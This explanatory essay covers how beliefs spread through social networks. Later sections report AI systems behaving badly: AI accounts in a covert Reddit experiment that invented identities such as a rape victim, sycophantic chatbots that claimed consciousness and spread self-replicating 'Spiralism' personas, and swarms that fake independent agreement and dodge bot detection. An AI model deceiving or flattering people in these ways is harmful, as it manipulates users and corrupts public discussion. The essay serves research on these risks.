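Complex contagion depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. If each meeting with someone who has a cold carries a 5% risk of infection, 20 meetings with that person carry a 64% risk (1 − 0.95²⁰). In a strict complex contagion, 20 conversations with one believer have no effect until the listener also encounters a second believer. A chatbot that repeats its case every day is still one source, unless people see several AI accounts as separate contacts.

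### A ring of acquaintances

Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, and each knows the two nearest people on each side. Everyone adopts a belief once two people they know hold it. If persons 10 and 11 start with the belief, persons 9 and 12 adopt it in the first round because each knows both of them. In the next round, person 8 adopts it because 9 and 10 hold it, and person 13 because 11 and 12 do. The belief spreads by one person in each direction per round and reaches the whole ring after 499 rounds.

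If everyone has four contacts chosen at random, the two original believers, who know each other, each have three other contacts among the remaining 998 people. The chance that they have a contact in common is about 1%. Otherwise, nobody knows both of them, and the belief never spreads beyond those two.

A simple contagion would spread faster through the random contacts, reaching six new people in the first round and up to 18 in the second, compared with four per round on the ring. This is why sociologists had long emphasized "weak ties" to distant acquaintances, which carry news quickly into new circles.

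Centola and Macy explain the difference by the width of the bridge between neighbouring groups, which is the number of ties connecting them. If a person adopts a belief only after *a* contacts have, the bridge needs *a*(*a* + 1) ÷ 2 ties, or three when *a* is two. On a ring where everyone has *z* contacts, the bridge has *z*(*z* + 2) ÷ 8 ties. That is also three when *z* is four, so removing any tie stops the belief from passing that point in one direction, though it can still arrive from the other way round. With ten contacts each, the bridge has 15 ties, more than it needs, so some could connect distant parts of the ring instead, which would speed up the spread. In simulations on large grids, a moderate number of random ties helped spread beliefs that needed few adopting contacts, but beyond a certain number the spread abruptly failed.

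Influential people don't necessarily solve this problem. Centola and Macy gave some people in their model enough status to convert all their contacts alone, and reduced everyone else's influence to keep the average constant. The belief still needed wide bridges to spread, because the new converts lacked that status when they tried to persuade the next group. A popular assistant has more contacts than any celebrity, but its converts would also lack its influence when they talked to their friends.

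### Centola's online health community

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the theory on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Centola randomly assigned each person to a place in one of 12 networks, where they had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Half of the networks were clustered, meaning that people's buddies tended to be connected to one another. In the other half, he rewired the ties at random but gave everyone the same number of buddies as in the matching clustered network.

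The behaviour was registering for an online health forum that nobody outside the study could find. In each network, messages went out from one randomly chosen starting point, inviting its neighbours to join. Each person who registered then triggered messages to their own neighbours. After three weeks, an average of 53.8% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

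People were significantly more likely to register after two messages than after one, and a third message added a smaller increase. Those who registered after several messages were also more active afterwards. More than 30% of those who registered after two messages and 40% after three came back to the forum, compared with fewer than 15% after one. This difference would matter a great deal to a movement that has to keep its members. But people who register after the first invitation may differ from those who register only after a third, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between networks.

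Registering for a free website is much easier than changing religion or politics. Centola expected that harder behaviours would need more reinforcement and depend even more on clustered ties.

### When one contact is sometimes enough

Each network in the experiment began with a single source, so some people must have registered after contact with only one adopter. The experiment was therefore not a strict complex contagion, in which everyone needs contact with at least two. This matters because even a small chance of adopting after one contact can reverse the advantage of clustering.

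In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) simulated 1,000 people who usually adopted a belief after two of their contacts had, but occasionally after only one had. They compared a ring, in which each person was tied to the four nearest people, with a network in which about half of the ties were random. The belief spread faster in the partly random network when the chance of adopting after one contact exceeded about 0.7% per round. The few people who adopt after one contact carry the belief across gaps in the ring, and it then spreads through the long ties to places it would otherwise reach much later.

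Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, varied the chance that people adopt a behaviour below and above a threshold number of contacts who have adopted it. Random networks usually spread behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the conditions that suited them best, clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population in no more than 22% of the combinations. For clustering to have that advantage, reaching the threshold had to make adoption nearly twice as likely per exposure, and studies of real behaviour rarely find a ratio above two. Wan and colleagues think Centola's experiment favoured clustering because participants had few contacts and each registration probably influenced others only briefly.

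The longer that influence lasts, the less persuasive each exposure has to be for a belief to spread. Someone with six contacts who adopted a belief from one of them has five left to convert. For the belief to keep spreading through random ties, each believer must convert at least one of those five on average. If believers have only one round to influence others, each exposure must succeed 20% of the time, but if they have five rounds, about 4% per round is enough. Religious and political believers can stay visible to their friends for decades, so even a low success rate could spread their beliefs through scattered acquaintances.

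But clustering keeps its advantage when almost nobody joins after meeting a single believer, however long believers remain influential. People are unlikely to need to meet several believers before adopting a casual opinion, but they might before joining a group that asks them to give up their job or family. So Centola and Macy's theory probably fits the sacrifices a belief system demands better than its ideas. People may hear the doctrine from a stranger and still want several friends to join with them before they commit.

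### Committed minorities

A small group that refuses to change its behaviour can sometimes change everyone else's. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Each round, the software paired members at random and showed both people the same picture of a face. The pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

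The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it, and in some groups all of them did. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, a difference of one person in a group of 24.

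A minority of confederates can win because ordinary members choose the name that has worked in their recent pairings. Someone who meets several confederates in a row may switch to the new name for a while and use it with others. If there are too few confederates, these converts soon meet the majority again and switch back, but if there are enough, each switch causes more.

The 25% figure depends on this set-up, and Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be universal. In their model, the threshold rises as people remember more past pairings, but stays well below half. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, cite other estimates ranging from 0.3% of a population, for changes in English and Spanish usage, to about 40%, for gender conventions in organizations.

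They simulated the naming game on records of who met whom at a French high school, with one committed person among 327, and the results suggest why the figure can be so low. When everyone else dropped the other name as soon as a conversation ended in agreement, the committed person made no progress. When people often kept both names in mind after agreeing, that one person converted the whole school in 95% of runs, because reluctance to settle on the majority's name kept the minority name in use. But when people were too reluctant, neither name took over and the two coexisted.

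Choosing a name for a face also differs from holding a conviction. The participants had no attachment to the old name and were paid to match their partners, so they could switch without believing anything new. Tipping points are therefore better evidence about public behaviour than about private belief. Public behaviour can still matter to a belief system, because a committed minority could change what seems acceptable to say even if it persuaded nobody. Fear for their reputation probably discouraged Costello and colleagues' newly persuaded participants from posting about their theories.

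Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* lists obstacles to such minorities outside the laboratory, including rival minorities, active resistance and too little contact with other people in the group. Group size also matters, because six accounts might make up a quarter of a small online forum, while a quarter of a country's adults is a mass movement. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), the confederates in the 2018 experiment were computer bots.

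### Averaging opinions

In contagion models, a person either holds a belief or doesn't. Many opinions change by degrees, and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model for these in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. Each person's weights reflect how much they trust each source and add up to 100%. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and people give their own opinion some weight, the group eventually agrees.

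A group can agree and still be wrong. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) modeled people who each start with an independent, imperfect estimate of a true value and average their estimates as DeGroot described. They proved that the consensus converges to the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Otherwise, that member's errors continue to affect the consensus. Whether people reach the truth does not depend on how quickly they agree.

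A source that influences everyone but never changes its own position is the extreme case. Suppose everyone gives it 10% of their weight and gives the other 90% to themselves and one another. Their distance from the source then shrinks by a tenth each round:

distance after *t* rounds = initial distance × 0.9ᵗ

Everyone's opinion eventually converges on the source's, even if each person always trusts other people nine times as much as the source. If the source stays at 100 on an opinion scale and everyone else starts at 50, they move to 55 after one round and 59.5 after two. After 20 rounds, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the distance remains, and they are at about 94. If people start with different opinions, nobody's distance from the source after 20 rounds is more than about 12% of the largest initial distance.

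The effect is this strong because nothing in the model pulls people back. If people also gave 10% weight to their original opinion in every round, they would stop at 75, halfway to the source. An opposing source at 0 with the same 10% weight would hold them at 50. The model also assumes that trust in the source never falls. If the source's weight halved every round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, about 81% of the initial distance between people and the source would never close. Constant trust is a doubtful assumption when an AI tries to mislead people, as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers showed.

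The 12% figure also assumes that everyone hears from the source in every round. If only one person in ten did, and the population mixed evenly, about 82% of the distance would be left after 20 rounds. Opinion would still eventually reach the source's position, because listeners would keep passing on its influence. In reality, people meet new arguments and forget old ones, and a round has no fixed length, so the 12% figure can't be converted into weeks or years. It mainly shows that a constant slant in a widely used source could matter more than the source's small weight suggests, provided people keep trusting it and nothing else pulls the other way.

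### Sharing evidence

People in DeGroot's model only exchange opinions. Philosophers who study social epistemics, or how a society forms, checks and shares its beliefs, often use models in which people also gather evidence about the world. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) found that more communication can leave people in such a model worse informed.

Suppose doctors are choosing between an old treatment, known to work for half of patients, and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows this yet. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently seems better, shares the results with contacts, and updates their beliefs rationally. But the doctors learn about the new treatment only while some of them are using it. If its first few patients do badly by chance and every doctor hears about them at once, they may all go back to the old treatment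 and get no further evidence to correct the mistake.

When the doctors are arranged in a ring and hear only from their neighbours, unlucky results in one place take longer to discourage everyone, so some doctors keep trying the new treatment long enough to discover that it works. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities were more likely to reach the right answer, but fully connected ones settled on an answer faster.

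Zollman later gave a historical example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea returned about three decades later and proved to be right.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) finds that the Zollman effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and options that are nearly as good as each other. When evidence is plentiful, a well-connected community is just as reliable as a sparsely connected one and reaches the answer sooner. The effect is therefore a poor general argument for limiting communication, but it does apply when evidence is scarce and most people consult the same source at the same time.

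O'Connor and Weatherall (2018) added distrust to this kind of model in *Scientific Polarization*. Their agents give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs differ from their own, and can ignore it altogether when the beliefs are very different. The community may then split into one group that has found the better option and another that no longer listens to the first group. This can happen even though everyone reports their results honestly and wants to know the truth.

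*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2021) extended the model to several unrelated questions. Agents who disagreed on one question trusted each other less on all of them. Over time, the population formed factions whose members agreed on every question. This is constraint in Converse's sense, but it arises without a leader who combines the answers into a package. The model shows that distrust could be enough to produce such packages, but it doesn't show that real ideologies formed this way.

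Real evidence can also mislead people if someone chooses which parts of it they see. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2020) modelled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, drawing on the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The propagandist in their model publicizes only genuine studies that, by chance, point to the wrong conclusion. Policymakers who hear from both the propagandist and some of the scientists can end up with a false belief, even while the scientists converge on the truth.

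Small studies make it much easier to mislead people by selectively quoting genuine results. Suppose a new treatment works for 55% of patients and the old one for 50%. If each study of the new treatment has ten patients, about 26% of the studies will record fewer than five successes, making the new treatment look worse than the old one. A propagandist could then quote about 26 genuine studies out of every 100. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in 1,000 would be misleading in this way. Checking the quoted studies one by one would reveal nothing wrong, as with a chatbot's paltering.

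### Contagion or like-minded friends

Beliefs can appear to spread between friends when they haven't. People tend to choose friends who resemble them, so two friends may join the same movement because they already had the same interests. They may also join because they read the same news or live in the same struggling town. In each case, believers would cluster even if none of them had influenced another.

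As evidence for complex contagion, Centola and Macy cite a study of the blogging site LiveJournal, in which people were more likely to join a community if their friends in it also knew one another. Those friends may have reinforced one another's influence. But close groups of friends are also likely to have a lot in common, so a person in the group probably shares the interest that drew the others in and may have joined for that reason instead.

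Researchers can greatly overestimate how much friends influence each other if they don't account for how similar friends already are. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) examined the adoption of a mobile application among 27 million users of an instant messaging service. It compared users whose friends had adopted the application with very similar users whose friends hadn't. More than half of the apparent contagion was due to similarity between friends, and earlier methods had overestimated the influence of friends by 300% to 700%. This method can only account for characteristics that researchers have measured, so some of the remaining apparent influence may also be due to similarity.

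Experimenters avoid the problem by deciding who is connected to whom. Centola assigned people to places in the network at random, so health buddies were no more alike than any two participants. Participants couldn't form or drop ties, and the forum was unavailable elsewhere, which ruled out advertising as a common cause. The difference between 53.8% and 38.3% must therefore come from the pattern of ties or from chance, and chance is unlikely. Centola and colleagues' naming experiment also assigned participants to groups at random and controlled the size of each minority.

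Experiments with random assignment show that people can influence one another, but they can't show how much of a real movement's spread comes from influence. The health buddies in Centola's experiment were anonymous strangers who could not talk to each other. Real friends may influence each other more, and Centola expected their similarity and affection to strengthen the effect of clustering. The same uncertainty affects studies of recruitment into religious movements, where converts often have friends who are already members. A group that grows mainly by attracting people who already agree with it may look just like one that is converting its neighbours, and the difference may not appear until the first group runs out of such people to recruit.

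## AI accounts inside online communities

Some people want to see several others adopt a belief before they do. If one operator runs many accounts on a discussion site, these readers may take each account for a separate person. The best-known trial of AI accounts posing as people took place on Reddit, without the consent of the site or its users.

### The University of Zurich experiment

On Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million users, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster awards a "delta" to a reply that convinces them to reconsider or modify their opinion. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to write some of the replies. They described the experiment in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

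The researchers randomly assigned posts to three versions of the AI. One received only the post. Another also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model made from the person's earlier posts. The third was fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best one.

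Personalized replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, replies based on the post alone 16.8%, and replies from the fine-tuned model 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human users. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error, so personalizing replies with guesses about the poster had no clear benefit, much as in the tests on 19 models. The fine-tuned version used only GPT-4o, while the others also used models from Anthropic and Meta, so fine-tuning may not be why it did worse.

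The AI accounts often claimed to be particular kinds of people. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found such claims in 43% of the 1,532 archived comments they analysed. The forum's moderators gave examples in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI. The researchers apologized for breaking that rule but argued that the subject's importance justified it. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.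 In their instructions to the model that guessed users' personal details, the researchers also falsely claimed that the users had consented.

The CMV Mod Team added that the committee had reviewed values-based arguments, but that the researchers had then switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

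### What the unpublished results support

The draft was never peer-reviewed, so its figures should be treated with more caution than those of a published experiment. The archive doesn't show which version of the AI wrote each comment, so outsiders can't recalculate the three success rates.

Some rough checks are still possible. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because the rest had since been deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas on those 478 posts. Even if it earned none on the deleted posts, its success rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, more than twice the human figure. Jaidka and Ahmed note publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. If that range held for all 33 accounts in the archive, between 13% and 26% of the comments earned a delta, which is consistent with the draft.

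The comparison with the human average is less informative than it looks because that average probably includes many hurried replies, while the AI's comments had a median length of 226 words and were each chosen over 15 alternatives. The draft's comparison with experienced users, who had each earned at least 30 deltas, is fairer. The personalized version outperformed 98% of them.

A delta also measures something different from a shift on a 100-point scale, because a poster can award the same delta for conceding a single point as for abandoning the whole opinion. The researchers did not ask anyone later whether the change had lasted. The posters had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so they were easier to persuade than most people.

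It is also unclear how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from the personal histories it invented. Posing as human made no immediate difference in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, but a rape survivor's account of a crime gives readers evidence that a claim to be human does not. Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to first-hand experience in 65% of the comments, though they did not test whether these appeals earned more deltas. The posters could not check whether the experiences were real, so inventing them was manipulation even where the rest of the argument was sound.

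The experiment mostly tested single AI replies, rather than a false crowd of AI accounts agreeing with each other. The archive contains 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, so almost every poster got just one AI reply, which competed with human ones. The experiment is therefore evidence that a covert account can be persuasive by itself, but it didn't measure how much several accounts acting together would add.

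### Conventions among language models

To act together, AI accounts need some way to agree. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of language models could reach agreement without a leader. They used the naming game, which Centola and colleagues had earlier run with people, paying them when they chose the same name as their partner.

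The agents picked letters from a list instead of naming faces, and both partners gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five interactions but not the fact that it belonged to a group. In groups of 24 choosing from ten letters, three of the four models settled on a single letter within 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

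The groups also developed preferences that the agents lacked at the start. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often, but groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, and groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so in 26 of 40. The cause was an asymmetry in how agents reacted to past failures. A Llama 3.1 agent went back to M 85% of the time after failing with M and then Q, but went back to Q only 45% of the time after failing with Q and then M. A developer who tested a single agent with no history would not have noticed the preference.

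Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The "stronger" letter is the one groups usually settled on.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the weaker letter | Needed to overturn the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
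| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The 0% threshold means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. Claude's threshold is close to the 25% that Centola and colleagues found among people, but the models' thresholds ranged from 0% to 67%, so no single threshold applies to all language models. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones could behave differently.

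A convention like this is not a belief. Neither letter is true or false, and an agent picks one to match its partner. A person can likewise drive on the left without thinking the left is better. The convention also exists only in the record of recent interactions in each agent's prompt. Without that record, the same model again chooses the two letters about equally often. Using M also doesn't affect anything else the agent does, whereas a belief system links one belief to others. AI agents that write religious texts produce something much more like a doctrine, but they could come to agree on the wording of a text in the same way that agents come to agree on a letter.

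Results about human groups do not necessarily apply to groups of models. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites an experiment with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Rearranging who played with whom did not change how much language models cooperated, although it typically changes how much people do.

### Swarms and false agreement

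*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that malicious AI swarms could combine persuasion with coordination. A swarm is a set of AI agents that keep the same identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. They adjust to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule.

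The main danger in their account is false agreement. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a factory is polluting a river, and each person who comments on it is right 60% of the time. One comment accusing the factory should leave the reader 60% sure. If five people independently make the accusation, the reader should be about 88% sure:

0.6⁵ ÷ (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88

If a single operator wrote all five comments, they provide no more evidence than one, and the reader should stay at 60%. A swarm would be more persuasive whenever readers mistake its accounts for independent people. The swarm could also make a belief seem socially safe to hold.

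Parts of this argument have evidence. The Zurich accounts were active in a busy forum for four months, and according to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the accounts' comments. One operator can also produce a large share of a community's comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced 32.4% of 405,707 comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to four accounts under one person's control. In the naming game, agents coordinated without a central plan, though only on letters.

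The harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe are forecasts, and they depend on how platforms rank posts, make money and moderate. The researchers point out that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They think AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held back human-run campaigns like this one. But cheaper messages don't solve the problem of reaching people, and no experiment has shown a swarm of AI accounts changing what a real community believes.

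Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to influence people indirectly by filling the web with text that later models will learn from. They cite Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Its design suggests that it is meant for the programs that collect training data. The number of websites doesn't show how much such text changes what a chatbot tells its users.

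### Group pressure in the laboratory

A swarm's advantage over one chatbot depends on whether people give in to a group of AI agents. In the standard experiment on group pressure, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), people went along with the group about 32% of the time, even though the right answer was obvious.

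Earlier experiments on whether people conform to machines had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one in which people did not conform to a group of robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed but adults mostly resisted. In a further experiment, people's preferences changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. A swarm could stage this by having one account convince another in public.

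Agreement among AI agents may also persuade people less than agreement among other people does. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites a study suggesting that users treat AI as a tool and don't see agreement among several agents as a sign of reliability. But it also cites evidence that a group of AI personas can influence people through a shared identity. That shared identity might influence even someone who discounts agreement among agents.

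Several experiments from 2026 test the effect of groups more directly. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), each participant discussed topics with three AI agents and rated their opinion and confidence after each of four cycles. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In a third, one agent began as the lone opponent and the others gradually joined it. The third version most closely resembles a swarm that makes a belief look as if it is catching on.

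In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed participants in grids of 25, where they chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Some grids contained only people, some only AI, and some half of each. The mixed grids ended up the least polarized, and neighbours in the all-human grids agreed less than those in the mixed grids. Gaubert and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and less polarization doesn't mean that the AI led people to a particular view.

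The samples can be very small. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) recruited 127 people from Chinese universities to develop shared descriptions of abstract shapes with partners. The share of AI agents ranged from 0% to 75%, but the 75% condition included only six people. The task is also closer to the naming game than to politics or religion.

Talking to an AI can influence how people later talk to each other. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 participants prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot. Chatbots that had opinions changed both the participants' views and how they then communicated with a human partner. This shows a first step in passing an AI's influence on to others, but the experiment doesn't measure group pressure because each person talked to only one chatbot.

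All of these experiments assigned people to a group or a chatbot. On a real forum, people can leave, ask someone they know or find a user who disagrees with the crowd. Asch found that group pressure weakened when even one other person gave the right answer. A group of fake accounts would therefore have to keep out or drown out honest dissent, which is difficult on an open site.

### Detection, verification and distrust

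Reddit's detection did better than the Zurich draft implies. A spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public. This is consistent with the moderators' post, which listed 13 accounts as still active out of the 34 that Jaidka and Ahmed report. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit left some accounts active until the moderators complained. Even the accounts Reddit removed had time to join discussions, so detection limits a covert campaign only if it comes early.

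Many detection systems look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. This worked on Moltbook, where the four accounts posted one after another about 12 seconds apart. A swarm that varied its timing and style would be harder to find, and these systems could also flag real activists, who post in coordinated bursts too. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection will never be perfect and aim to make manipulation more expensive and riskier for the operator.

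Platforms can also check that each account belongs to a person. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, a 2026 study, cites a press report that Reddit might soon ask to see users' faces to keep AI bots out. Such checks would make it harder to run hundreds of accounts, but people can sell verified accounts and criminals can hijack them. Millions of internet users have no identity documents, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting people verify themselves to a platform while posting under a pseudonym.

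People discount strangers who don't seem to belong, which gives communities a long-standing protection against outside influence. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which conformity was 58% when the pressure came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from outsiders. An unfamiliar account with an odd opinion should therefore have little influence. But an operator can use a false identity to get around this, since people may treat an account that claims to share their background as an insider.

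If people respond by distrusting every stranger, they also lose honest conversations. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researcher Sara Gilbert asks whether r/changemyview can still serve its purpose if its members suspect they are talking to bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to retreat into private groups and others to accuse real users of being AI. Private groups are harder for AI accounts to enter, but fewer outsiders would be there to contradict an account that got in.

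## Spiralism, a belief system that grew out of chatbot conversations

Spiralism is a loose, quasi-religious belief system that appeared among people who thought their chatbot had become conscious. It is named after "the Spiral", a vague symbol of AI consciousness, unity and growth through repeated cycles. Followers also tend to believe that AI deserves rights and that they have a special role in spreading the news. People brought the AI's writing into the groups where Spiralism spread, so nobody had to plant AI accounts there.

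Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, described the movement in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. She had spent about a month reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. Most of the people she found did not seem psychotic. They were posting long mystical texts, largely written by ChatGPT, and encouraging others to "awaken" their own chatbots. *Part Two*, an episode of the podcast Behind the Bastards, mentions a July 2025 Reddit thread that had already described the pattern.

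### From awakening to recruiting

The Verge published a long report on the movement in 2026, *AI bots started a religion — humans immediately followed*. According to Știrile ProTV's summary, *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, many cases began with an ordinary conversation. The user revealed personal things over a long exchange, came to feel a bond with the chatbot, and then asked what it believed. The chatbot gradually began to write about its own consciousness, AI rights and the secrets of the universe.

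A teacher told Rolling Stone that her partner of seven years had changed in four or five weeks. He first used ChatGPT to organize his day and soon treated it as a trusted companion. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes her as saying that he cried while reading its messages aloud, and that in them the chatbot called him things like "spiral starchild" and "river walker".

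Lopez found that the user usually then introduced the chatbot's new persona on Reddit, with a short preamble of their own and a long manifesto by the AI. Users called such a pair a "dyad", and the human often received the title "Flamebearer", because fire stood for the AI's self-awareness. The same words kept turning up, including "recursion", "resonance", "lattice", "harmonics" and "fractals", according to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*. Their meaning was much less consistent. Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* mentions one post that placed the spiral in the space between words in an AI's thinking, while other followers told people to walk it.

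According to *Parasitic AI* by CivAI, a non-profit that teaches the public about AI, the user and chatbot went on to start a project in about 30% of cases. Some users wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights, and others founded a website, a Discord server or a forum on Reddit. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed their posts, which pushed people towards forums of their own, such as r/EchoSpiral. There, some of them copied messages back and forth so two chatbots could converse. By July 2025, Lopez was finding accounts where the AI wrote almost every comment and the human no longer signed them.

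### How a conversation can become a doctrine

Researchers don't know exactly why this happened, but several partial explanations fit together.

The process starts with a language model's ability to play many characters, which Anthropic compares to that of an author who has learned from training data to write them. The helpful assistant is only one of these characters, and long conversations can pull a model away from it. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on openly available models in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about the model's identity caused much more of this drift than coding and writing tasks did. Someone who confides in a chatbot for weeks and then asks whether it is conscious is giving it both emotional disclosures and philosophical questions.

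Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, then strengthens the new character. If the user hints that there is someone inside the machine, a sycophantic model agrees. Its reply becomes part of the text it continues from, which makes similar replies more likely. Lopez also found a few personas that opposed Spiralism, and they seemed to mirror users who opposed it. This suggests the models were following their users at least as much as leading them.

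Memory lets a persona return the next day. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to draw on past chats, and users credited this with helping their personas emerge. But cases had already jumped at the start of April. Lopez therefore suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March started the wave. The late April version that became notorious for flattery came too late to have started it. Memory probably did more to keep the personas going than to create them.

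The user also has to want something from the exchange. Lopez found many kinds of followers, including grandmothers, teenagers and successful developers, but three traits seemed especially common: an interest in mysticism, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and a history of mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury. Romantic role-play with AI did not seem to matter. She inferred these traits from what people posted and had no comparison group, so they can suggest further research but can't be used to estimate anyone's risk. Many followers struck her as hopeful and energized, convinced that a new era was beginning and that they were special for noticing it early. She thought the chatbots had created this sense of importance, but a commenter on her essay argued that they had more likely reinforced an existing one.

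Publishing lets the process start again with someone else. Followers shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another chatbot, and "spores", longer files that preserve a particular persona so it can be recreated in a different model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, GPT-5, and about half worked. Some followers also published manifestos so that AI companies would collect them and train future models on them.

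Lopez calls many of these personas parasitic, because they reinforced false beliefs in their users and got those users to create more personas. She thinks this can happen without the AI intending it, just as a biological parasite doesn't need a plan. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, uses the analogy to predict that personas that make their users post a lot should do more harm than personas that stay in private chats. Testing this would require access to private chats as well as public posts.

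One commenter objected that the analogy leaves out what the followers believe. If people think a conscious being is in trouble and needs their help, it is natural for them to post its messages on Reddit. An account of Christianity that treated the Bible as a text that infects people, and never mentioned what Christians believe, would explain very little about them. This is a good objection. Lopez replied that a parasite's host may act willingly and for kind reasons. That is true, but it doesn't explain why these particular texts moved people when most chatbot output doesn't. The chatbots' claim to be conscious was probably a large part of the reason, and even users who thought hard about that claim had no way to check it.

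### One source or many converts

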